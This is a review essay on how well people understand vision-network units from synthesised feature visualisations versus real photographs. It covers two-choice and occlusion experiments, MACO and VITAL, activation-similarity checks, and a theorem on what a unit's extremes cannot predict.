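Knowing about neural networks made no significant difference. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked because they looked especially interpretable. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, although a test that pooled both kinds found a small effect. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign that the attractive pictures in publications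 are very unrepresentative.

The results behind the averages differed greatly between units. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthesised images and nine with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. Participants also disagreed about how intuitive the synthesised images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

### Was the comparison fair?

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the queries were also photographs that strongly activated the unit. Borowski and colleagues defend this test on the grounds that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthesis often say it shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, because it doesn't depend on natural images. If it does, the extra precision didn't help participants predict responses to photographs.

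The reply is fair if the goal is to predict activations on photographs, but weaker if the goal is to find causes.

The synthesised images also activated the channels roughly ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. The researchers tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Participants with synthesised references therefore had to reason from images that activated the channels more strongly than any photograph does.

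### Nine networks

Researchers had developed the visualisation method largely on InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with nine networks and 767 units. Over 1,900 people online gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

They made synthesised images for seven of the nine networks, and photographs helped people more than synthesised images for all seven. They left out the two vision transformers because the only available method depended on a step they found hard to justify.

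One of these networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Gradient ascent on such a network should produce fewer meaningless patterns, so it was a favourable test for synthesised images. People did predict responses better with its synthesised images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50 or any other network except InceptionV1, but photographs still helped them far more.

The researchers mainly asked whether larger networks or larger training sets make units easier to understand. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all of them, and none was easier than InceptionV1. With synthesised images, accuracy tended to be lower for the better classifiers. Some of that decline may come from the visualisation method, because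 the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit but kept the other choices earlier work had made for InceptionV1.

With photographs, people were right more often when they rated themselves as confident, for almost every network, but with synthesised images this was true for two networks at most. So people misread synthesised images more often, and they usually couldn't tell when they had.

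These findings cover networks and methods from 2023 or earlier. No one has tested the result about photographs against newer, more realistic synthesised images.

### Less extreme photographs

The queries in these experiments came from the extremes of the activation range. To test how much people had learned, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme queries for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and left the references unchanged.

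In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. With queries from that level, accuracy with synthesised images fell close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test synthesised images at those two lower levels because accuracy could hardly fall further.

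Some loss was inevitable, because the two queries now differed less in activation. Another possible cause is that the references may have shown one thing that excites the unit while the queries contained another. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by plotting the activations of 15 units from InceptionV1, and found a single smooth hump with no separate peak at high activations. They infer that the harder queries probably involve the same behaviour as the easy ones.

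This inference seems too quick to me. A smooth hump can contain different kinds of images at different activation levels, as with the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to skiing and more weakly to dogs. If many neurons are like that, people may have understood the references and still failed on the queries.

The high scores in the easy task apply only to the most extreme photographs, which account for a small part of a typical ResNet-50 channel's effect on the classifier. Someone who scores 90% may have little idea how the unit behaves most of the time.

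### Correct answers that need little understanding

Some of the accuracy in the two-choice task doesn't come from understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with the strongly activating references replaced by photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range. These carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have scored about 50%, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

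The help probably came from the weakly activating references, which were still on the screen. If they all show corn and one of the queries shows corn, the other query must be the answer, whatever it contains. Some participants in the 2020 experiments had described the same strategy.

This makes it risky to rank networks by their raw scores. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer is a few points ahead once we subtract each network's own baseline.

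Elimination could also explain part of the advantage of photographs, because a photograph of corn is easier to match to another photograph of corn than a synthesised image is. But it can't explain all of it, because in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants still did better with photographs (73% correct) than with synthesised images (65%) when they saw a single strongly activating image and had nothing to eliminate.

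People can score well above 50% even when the network is untrained. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) showed people a cluster of 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and asked which of two other clusters it resembled, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. People were right 96% of the time for a network trained on labelled photographs, and 68% of the time for an untrained one. An untrained channel still responds more to some colours and textures than to others, and people can see this. A score of 68% therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to detect anything. The tasks differ, so we can't subtract this figure from the earlier ones, but it suggests that 50% is too low a baseline.

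### More realistic synthesis

VITAL synthesises images whose activations match those of real photographs, so it might close the gap between synthesised and real images. Görgün and colleagues tested the method on people twice.

In the first study, 58 people rated, from 1 to 5, how well a synthesised image matched the name of a class and how well images for units inside the network matched the photograph patches that most excite those units. They also described images in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the hidden class name. VITAL's images received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as those from the other methods. Descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the class names, by more than 0.2 at the median on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

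These results show that people can recognise what VITAL draws, but they are weak evidence about what the units respond to. In the second task, people compared the image with the same kind of patches that VITAL imitates, so a method that copied one of the patches would have got an excellent rating. In the other two tasks, an image scored better if it looked like its class, so adding the usual background could only help.

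The second study asked 42 participants to make predictions in an occlusion task, where both queries are the same photograph with a different part hidden in each. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes this task for testing MACO.

| Method | Correct, output classes | Correct, units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
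| Fourier method | 90% | 87% |

DeepInversion also uses statistics of real images, but it can't visualise units inside the network. The design implies that each method received 42 answers for classes and 126 for inner units, so VITAL led MACO by three answers for classes and eight for inner units. The study covered only four classes and nine inner units, all from ResNet50, so the lead might not hold for other classes, units or networks.

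Neither study included real photographs as a competing explanation. VITAL may produce the synthesised images that help people most, but we don't know whether they help more than nine real photographs, which are very easy to find.

### Newer tasks

Other recent studies have used tasks other than choosing between two pictures, though they haven't compared the two kinds of explanation. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to name two sparse autoencoder features from their most activating photographs, then predict on a scale from 0 to 2 how strongly each feature would respond to parts of new photographs. Most of them correctly named "branches" and "water", but their predictions were only moderately accurate, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations. The study is very small, but its results fit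 those for the less extreme queries.

For their main study, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task and tested 377 people on features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image and nine photographs, with heatmaps marking the areas of the photographs that mattered. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature would respond. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. Other participants described the features and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although independent participants agreed least about what those features were.

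The clicking task comes closer to testing whether participants know what causes the activation. A method called RISE finds the correct area by hiding random parts of the photograph and recording how the activation changes. Someone who clicks on a bird's beak when the feature responds to its plumage will usually get a lower score. But the heatmaps beside the references were made the same way, so participants had already seen the results of some interventions. Their success therefore can't be credited to the photographs or to the synthesised image alone.

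### Predicting a response without knowing its cause

In the two-choice experiments, photographs helped people predict a unit's activations on other photographs more than synthesised images did, but this doesn't establish that photographs show what causes the activations. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves mention the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose top photographs will probably show birds.

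Suppose that 95% of the strongly activating photographs for this unit show a whole bird. The other 5% show feathers without a bird, perhaps on a hat. The weakly activating photographs contain neither. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects birds will be right whenever the query shows a bird, and will guess when it shows a hat. The expected score is

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 97.5\%$$

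A participant who knows that feathers are the cause will score 100%, 2.5 points more than the other participant. That difference is about the size of the margin of error in the first experiment. If feathers never appeared without birds, both participants would get the same score, however many trials they did.

The references and the queries come from the same collection, so whatever accompanies the cause in one also accompanies it in the other. A correlate therefore predicts the response nearly as well as the cause does, and may predict it better. For example, a third participant might see a synthesised image that shows only plumage and correctly conclude that the unit responds to feathers. If the bird is small or blurred in 20% of the strongly activating photographs, this participant doesn't notice feathers in those and has to guess. The expected score is $0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} =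 90\%$. This participant has identified the cause but scores lower than the one who was looking for birds.

These numbers are invented, and the experiments don't show that this is why photographs helped people more. Synthesised images may have helped less simply because they are hard to interpret. But the example shows that images can score lower on this task and still show the cause more accurately.

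Participants may not need a theory about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues asked them which set of references fitted the query better, and deliberately worded the question so that people could answer without knowing what the task was about. Participants in the earlier experiments said they matched colours, edges and repeated patterns. Colin and colleagues mention a later automated version that replaces human judgements with a measure of how similar the images look. Its scores correlate with people's, as we would expect if people were mostly matching pictures by appearance.

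Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond, and can recognise it, should do better than chance on ordinary photographs that contain it. The near-chance results at the 99th percentile therefore suggest that people didn't learn the causes of those activations from synthesised images, either because the images didn't show them or because people couldn't make them out. This is evidence against the claim that synthesis separates causes from correlates in a way that people can use, at least for the two networks tested. People's success with photographs doesn't show that photographs separate the two, because people can succeed by following correlates.

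To distinguish a participant who thinks the unit responds to birds from one who thinks it responds to feathers, we would need queries on which their predictions differ, such as a feathered hat beside a plucked chicken. Such pairs are rare among a unit's most and least activating photographs, so a researcher would usually have to search for them or make them by editing a picture.

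## Can people predict what happens when part of an image is hidden?

A researcher can make a pair of photographs that separates the cause of a unit's activation from its correlates by changing part of a single photograph, most simply by covering it. In a 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a unit more strongly.

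This was the first direct test on people of the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates causes from correlates. Zimmermann and colleagues say that comments on their group's previous study prompted it, including some from Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Feature Visualization*. In that previous study, by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted activations better with photographs (92% correct) than with synthesised images (82%), but they could have relied on something that only correlated with the activations.

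### Why an intervention is a better test

Someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how an intervention will change its activation. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, and most of the photographs that activate it most strongly show a bird on a branch. Someone who understands this will expect the activation to drop a lot when a square covers the bird's wing, but hardly at all when the square covers the branch. Someone who thinks the unit responds to branches will expect the opposite.

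The researchers adapted a task that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed for evaluating explanations, in which people work out how to change an input to get a different output. The researchers instead had people choose between two given changes, which is easier and made it possible to test hundreds of people.

### Two covered copies of one photograph

The experiment used 18 randomly chosen units from InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, the researchers took ImageNet photographs that activated it very strongly. They covered part of each photograph with a 90-by-90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square's sides were 40% as long as the photograph's, so it hid about a sixth of the photograph.

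A computer tried the square in every possible position and recorded the unit's activation each time. Participants saw two copies of the image, one with the square where activation was lowest and one with it where activation was highest, and had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The instructions didn't mention units or activations, and described the references as images that a machine "favored". Someone guessing would be right half the time.

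Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference image:

- nine images synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization*, including its term for making them differ
- the nine photographs that activated the unit most, apart from those in the questions
- five such photographs and four synthesised images
- the nine photographs again, blurred except for one square patch, which the computer had placed so as to keep the activation as high as possible
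- no reference images

The participants were 323 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and two experts, the paper's first two authors. The results for each kind of reference come from 50 online participants who passed quality checks. They had to answer four easy practice questions correctly in a row, get at least two of three obvious questions right during the experiment, and spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions. The rules were slightly different for participants without references. Each person answered 18 questions, one for each unit.

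The researchers also checked whether the squares had made the photographs too unusual for the network. For 97.8% of the images, the classifier's five most likely classes before and after covering overlapped. This check is fairly lenient and tests the classifier's final output rather than the unit, but it suggests that the squares didn't completely disrupt the network.

### A small benefit from any reference image

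| Reference images | Correct, online participants | Correct, experts | Seconds per question, online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% | 7.1 |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% | 6.1 |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% | 7.8 |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% | 9.0 |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 |

The margins of error for accuracy are between 3 and 5 points. (The paper gives 68% for synthesised images in its abstract and 67% in its results section.) Synthesised images helped people a little, as did the other kinds of reference. Among the online participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

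The two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, even though they had designed the task, so it is unlikely that the online scores were low because people weren't trying. The experts did best with photographs, but two people are too few to show which images are better. They also answered the same questions again for each kind of reference.

Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthesised images give people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives. Their results are also evidence against the worry that photographs mislead people about causes, because people who saw photographs did no worse than those who saw synthesised images.

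Neither conclusion is very precise. The difference between the two groups was zero, give or take about 5 points, and having any references at all helped by only about 7 points. So one kind of image could be considerably more useful than the other without the experiment showing it.

### Answering without an explanation

People without references were right 60% of the time, so the photographs themselves must have given something away. The researchers tried out some simple rules that ignore the references:

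| Rule for choosing a copy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Leave the centre of the picture visible | 49% |
| Leave visible the part that people are most likely to look at | 61% |
| Leave the main object visible | 63% |
| Leave visible the part with more variation in its pixels | 63% |

For the third rule, three of the authors judged which copy hid less of the main object, and 63% is the average of their individual scores. With a majority vote, the rule scored 70%, higher than any group of online participants. The researchers counted 58 of the 180 questions as coin flips because there was no clear main object or no agreement about it. The rule must therefore have been right in about 80% of the other 122.

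This makes the 67% less impressive, because a person could reach it by noticing that the photograph shows a dog and choosing the copy where the dog is visible, without learning anything about the unit. Perhaps the references sometimes only prompted people to look for an object.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how much people agreed in their answers. Kappa is 0 if two people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.33 between people who saw photographs, 0.28 between people who saw no references, and only 0.14 between people who saw synthesised images. The synthesised images apparently drew people away from the obvious choice, but not all in the same way. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are more familiar with them.

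The people who saw photographs agreed more with the rule about where people look (0.40) than with one another, so they may have relied heavily on whatever stood out in the picture.

### Easy and difficult units

Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. For most units, people were close to chance or a little above it. They did well on one unit in the eighth of the nine layers, which seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black that is easy to see in both the references and the questions. They did clearly worse than chance on only one unit, in the second layer, where neither the references nor the photographs in the questions make it obvious what the unit responds to.

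Some questions were also harder because the two squares had similar effects. The researchers measured this with the relative activation difference,

$$d = \frac{a(x_{\text{high}}) - a(x_{\text{low}})}{a(x)}$$

where $x$ is the uncovered photograph and the other two are its covered copies. If the activation is 10 without a square and 9 or 3 with one, $d$ is 0.6. If it is 9 or 8, $d$ is only 0.1. This difference varied widely, although the researchers had chosen the best and worst positions for every photograph, and people tended to be right more often when it was larger.

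We should expect small differences for some units, because the activation here is an average over all positions in the picture. If a unit responds to gravel and gravel fills the photograph, a square hides about a sixth of the gravel wherever it is placed, so even a participant who knows that the unit responds to gravel has to guess.

To make the copy with the higher activation, the computer looked for the position that left the activation highest. In some photographs, that position may have covered something that suppressed the unit. Experiments by Hesse and colleagues on absent concepts suggest that such suppressors are common. References that show only what excites a unit can't help people predict the effect of covering them.

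### What the task can detect

People did no better with blurred photographs than with ordinary ones, and this is the best reason to doubt that the task measures causal understanding well. The computer had found the patch that mattered most in each blurred photograph by trying out different positions, so these references already contained the results of interventions. They were the most direct help available for a participant who needed to know which part of a picture causes the activation.

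People may have been unable to use the help. Blurring removes the context that makes a patch recognisable, and these participants took the longest to answer. But the task may also be too coarse for what they learned to improve their answers, and the size of the square suggests that it often is.

Like the grey square that Zeiler and Fergus moved over a pomeranian, a square that hides a sixth of the picture will often cover a dog's eyes and much of its face together. A participant who believes in the face will then choose the same copy as one who knows it is the eyes. A lawn mower on grass gives a different result, because a square can cover the mower and leave most of the grass:

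| The unit responds to | The participant believes it responds to | Copy chosen | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's eyes | The eyes | Eyes visible | Yes |
| A dog's eyes | The whole face | Face visible | Yes |
| A lawn mower | A lawn mower on grass | Mower visible | Probably |
| A lawn mower | Grass | Mower covered | No |

The task can therefore detect when someone has mistaken a correlate in another part of the image for the cause, but it mostly can't detect when someone's idea of the cause is too broad. The second mistake is the more likely one with dataset examples and with images synthesised under a strong prior. For example, few people who see nine dog faces will conclude that the unit responds to the sofa behind the dog.

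We can estimate how many informative questions the experiment would have needed. Suppose everyone who saw synthesised images knew the true cause, everyone who saw photographs believed in a correlate, and this affected their answers to only 5% of the questions. If the first group got all of these questions right and the second got them all wrong, the groups would differ by 5 percentage points in accuracy, which is about the margin of error. If only half of each group held these beliefs, the experiment would have needed twice as many such questions to produce the same difference.

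People did no worse with photographs, which suggests that photographs rarely mislead people about which part of a picture matters, but it is little evidence that people can tell whether a neuron responds to an eye or to a face.

Zimmermann and colleagues say that the fixed size and shape of the squares limited how precisely they could cover the decisive part. They also recommend testing more units, other networks, other ways of making the images and more complex interventions. They gave each participant only one kind of reference partly so that other researchers could add new kinds without repeating the whole experiment.

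### Where the advantage of photographs went

Before the main experiment, photographs had looked much more helpful than synthesised images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether online participants would reproduce this by repeating the older task, with two different photographs as the choices, on the same platform. They tested 130 people with each kind of reference on units from nine layers. People were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthesised images, each with a margin of 3 points.

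Online participants can therefore do 19 points better with photographs than with synthesised images, but in the occlusion task they did equally well with both. The score for synthesised images was almost the same in both tasks, while the score for photographs fell from 84% to 67%. Without any references, people did little better than chance in the older task but scored 60% in the occlusion task. Compared with those baselines, synthesised images also helped less in the occlusion task, but the drop was much larger for photographs.

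We would expect this if photographs had helped people mainly by letting them match whole scenes. Someone whose references all show birds on branches can easily pick out the one photograph with a bird on a branch, but matching the scene doesn't help when both choices are copies of that photograph.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the occlusion task may be harder and leave less room for any explanation to help. Good and bad explanations would then lead to similar scores. No group of online participants scored above 67%, and even the experts never scored above 73%.

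### The same task with MACO

Two years later, Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to test MACO, their method of synthesising images with a fixed amount of detail. They recruited 191 people online and assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, one saw MACO images with the transparency map, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no references. Every participant answered 57 questions, one for each of 19 classes in three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

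All the units were output units, which stand for classes such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "computer mouse". In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares in the original way, and the square that left the activation highest was often on the background. People without any references could choose the copy in which the obvious object was still visible, and they were right 83% of the time. For the main study, the researchers therefore moved that square onto an object of another class in the same photograph, or onto a different part of the same object.

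They report the results as differences in log-odds. If people are right with probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

To give an idea of what the differences mean, the last column below assumes that people without references were right 60% of the time, as in the 2021 experiment:

| Reference images | Log-odds compared with no references | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|
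| Method of *Feature Visualization* | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency map | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency map | 0.92 | 79% |

The differences for MACO are clearly significant, both against no references and against the older method. People did slightly better without the transparency map, which fades out the areas that mattered less during the search, but that difference wasn't significant.

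The older method's estimate of 0.26 follows from the other differences and wasn't statistically significant. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people to understand deeper models and that the older method does not. But the estimate is almost the same as in 2021, when a rise from 60% to 67%, or 0.30 in log-odds, was significant. Together, the two studies suggest that the older images help a little.

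People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. A statistical model in which each kind of image helped by the same amount on all three networks fitted about as well as one in which the benefit could vary between networks. So there is no clear sign that MACO's advantage was larger for the transformer, although MACO's main purpose is to make synthesis work on newer networks like it.

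The analysis leaves out 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which means about 21 or fewer right answers out of 57. Even if all 191 people had been guessing, we would expect fewer than 17 to score that low, so some of the 17 probably misunderstood the question and picked the wrong copy on purpose. Removing people who did that is reasonable. But very misleading references could also push someone below chance, and Fel and colleagues don't report how many of the 17 came from each group.

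### What MACO's success means for causes

MACO constrains the image more tightly than the older method, and people made better predictions about interventions with it. This is evidence that tighter constraints don't always make an image a worse guide to causes. It fits the view that an image's value as a guide depends on which correlations the regulariser contains, since MACO's fixed magnitudes contain no objects.

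However, output units make the task easier in a way that has little to do with causes. Once a participant recognises a peacock in the reference images, the best strategy is to choose the copy that shows more of it. This works whether the classifier relies on the bird's neck, tail or overall shape. MACO's images are easier to recognise than the older method's, so they would have helped people in this way even if they had shown nothing about which part of the bird matters.

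The questions in which both squares covered parts of the same object would be more informative. If one square hides a peacock's tail and the other its neck, recognising the peacock isn't enough to answer. Fel and colleagues don't give separate results for these questions, so we can't tell how much of MACO's advantage comes from them.

The study also had no group that saw real photographs. Nine photographs of peacocks would make the class immediately obvious, so they might well have been at least as useful as MACO's images. Fel and colleagues themselves recommend using synthesised images alongside other methods.

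Given the pilot study for MACO, the high scores for output classes in VITAL's later occlusion study are also hard to interpret unless we know how well people answer the same questions without references. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel tested people on units inside a network, but asked them to match sets of images rather than predict the effect of an intervention.

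The 2021 experiment seems to be the only one to compare synthesised images with real photographs by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention, and it used only 18 units of one network. A more sensitive version would need smaller or more carefully shaped changes, such as covering a dog's eyes but not the rest of its face.

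## Is a weakly regularised image a safer guide?

Weak regularisation reduces the risk that a prior will add correlates to a synthesised image, but that may not make the image a reliable guide to causes. Experiments on people can't fully settle whether it does, because people may fail to recognise the true cause even when an image shows it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tested weakly regularised images on the network itself. They compared its activations for synthesised images and photographs, and concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that knowing the extremes of a unit's range can't guarantee good predictions about the rest of it.

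### Comparing activations layer by layer

The experiment used output units of InceptionV1, since we know which class each should respond to. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for these units with the method of *Feature Visualization*, which relies on random transformations and has no learned prior.

A good image for the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, including any that respond to paws. To measure this for a pair of images, the researchers ranked all the activations in a layer for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then put the average correlations on a common scale:

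$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares synthesised images with photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs from different classes. If the three values in some layer were 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that a synthesised image of a cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class, such as pizza, are.

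The researchers used ten random classes, with ten synthesised images for each. They estimated that comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years. The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low scores are a problem in layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one. Scores were also low in the earliest layers, but that isn't a problem, because an image can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object.

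A reviewer asked whether the synthesised images failed only because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore calculated new baselines from NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing still produced much more similar activations than a synthesised image and a photograph of its class. So ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, although synthesised images may be far more unfamiliar than NINCO's photographs.

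Görgün and colleagues found a related problem when they gave five classifiers the images that they had synthesised for the classifiers' own output units. The table shows how often each classifier assigned an image to the intended class:

| Classifier | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
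| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 90% |

Guessing would give 0.1%, so even the Fourier images contain something relevant. But the classifier put most of them in the wrong class, even though the search was designed to raise the right class's score. One likely reason is that the search does nothing to keep the other classes' scores down. Görgün and colleagues also think that the images contain irrelevant features that mislead the classifier. The figures depend a lot on the set-up. For example, Fel and colleagues had found that ConvNeXt recognised 96% of the MACO images they made for a different network.

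### What the comparison penalises

Geirhos and colleagues call their comparison a sanity check, and weakly regularised images clearly fail it. However, an image that isolates a cause should leave out the many correlates found in photographs of a class, so even a perfect picture of the cause might get a low score.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, each either on or off, and every photograph of a dog turns on the same 20, including two for snouts and others for ears, fur and grass. An unrelated photograph also turns on 20 channels, four of which are among the dog photographs' 20 by chance. The dog unit depends only on the two snout channels.

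| Image | Channels on | Shared with a dog photograph | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog photograph | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Unrelated photograph | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Snout alone | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Snout plus 18 random channels | 20 | about 5 | about 0.08 |
| Whole dog on grass, from a learned prior | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The picture that shows only the cause scores 0.29, and the one with all the correlates scores 1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass will pass the check with no warning that the cows don't matter. They present a good score as necessary, though not sufficient, for a trustworthy image, but the snout example suggests it may not be necessary.

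This objection doesn't fully explain the results. The snout alone scores 0.29, while the real images scored close to zero in many layers. A real class unit probably also depends on much more than a snout, so a clean picture of all its causes should score higher than that. The results look more like the fourth row, where the image may contain the natural cause but also activates many channels unrelated to dogs.

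Those extra patterns may also cause the unit to activate, but not when the network classifies a photograph. Weak regularisation therefore makes the image less likely to show a correlate but more likely to show a cause that never occurs in practice.

The layout of the images may also have lowered the scores. The researchers compared activations position by position, but synthesised images often repeat one pattern across the whole image, whereas a photograph usually has one main object. A synthesised image could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places. Averaging each channel over its positions would remove this effect. Counting only the channels that influence the class unit would also help, because irrelevant features such as grass would no longer raise an image's score.

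A method can score very highly without isolating what excites a unit. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it, with regularisation, so that it excites a unit more. The activations for the resulting images correlated with those for natural images more strongly than natural images' activations correlated with one another. But if the starting photograph shows a cow on grass, much of the grass may remain only because nothing removed it.

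### Two units with the same extremes

The second argument in *Don't trust your eyes* is mathematical and applies to any method that shows where a unit's activation is highest and lowest. Suppose that a picture can be described by a single number $x$, the share of it that is striped. Unit A starts to respond only when more than half of the picture is striped, while unit B reaches its maximum as soon as half of it is:

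$$f_A(x) = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad f_B(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

```
activation
1.0 |                    B   B   B   B   B   *
0.8 |                B                   A
0.6 |            B                   A
0.4 |        B                   A
0.2 |    B                   A
0.0 |*   A   A   A   A   A
    +-----------------------------------------
     0                  0.5                  1
            share of the picture that is striped
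```

Both units have an activation of 0 for a plain picture and 1 for a fully striped one, so the same two pictures illustrate their extremes. (Other pictures would do equally well because each unit's response is flat in places, but giving those flat parts a very slight slope would fix that.) For a half-striped picture, unit A's activation is 0 and unit B's is 1. Someone who has seen only the extremes can't tell which of these activations a unit will have.

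To state this generally, let $f(x)$ be the activation for a picture $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualisation provides four things:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

These are the least and most activating pictures and the activations they produce. Now take any rule that turns $\Phi(f)$ into a prediction $\hat{f}(x)$ for every picture. The rule could be a formula or a person's judgement. One very simple rule is always to predict the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule and every $f$, there is a function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

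$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \hat{f}(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses a pair of functions like $f_A$ and $f_B$. Because their extremes are the same, the rule must make the same predictions for both. At the halfway point the functions differ by the whole range, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The rule therefore can't reliably predict whether the activation there is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

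Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, since a single artificial neuron can calculate $f_A$. Knowing that the function is monotonic doesn't help either, because both units are monotonic: more stripes never lower their activation.

Knowing that the function is convex, so that its graph never bends downwards, reduces the worst-case error from half the range to a quarter at best. Convexity rules out unit B but not a unit C with $f_C(x) = x$. For a half-striped picture, unit A's activation is 0 and unit C's is 0.5, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

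### When the extremes are enough

There are a few exceptions. One measurement is enough if the activation is constant, and two at different points are enough if it is a straight-line function of a single number. Knowing a low limit on how fast the activation changes can also be enough. For example, if the striped unit's activation can't rise faster than $x$ does, it has to follow $f(x) = x$ to get from 0 to 1.

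With two numbers, even straight-line functions can cause trouble. Let $x_1$ be the amount of red in a picture and $x_2$ the amount of green, each between 0 and 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 1 - x_2$$

The first unit, $f$, responds only to red, and the second, $g$, responds only to the absence of green. A picture with full red and no green maximises both units, and one with full green and no red minimises both. But if a picture has full red and full green, $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.

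Geirhos and colleagues note in an appendix that regularisation could make such functions predictable. For example, if we subtract the squared-pixel penalty $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ from each activation and maximise again, the best picture for $f$ is half-strength red and the best picture for $g$ is blank. The penalty removes the red from $g$'s picture because that unit doesn't need it.

This penalty makes the images a better guide to causes because it favours an empty picture, which a learned prior does not. Regularising less is therefore not always safer. Weak regularisation can also leave the search stuck on an uninformative image. This may have happened when Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw a muddy texture that turned into cables under stronger transformations.

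### What the missing guarantee means

The theorem shows that every way of reading visualisations fails for some functions, but not that the units of trained networks are usually such functions. It is therefore compatible with the finding that people who see synthesised images predict activations better than chance.

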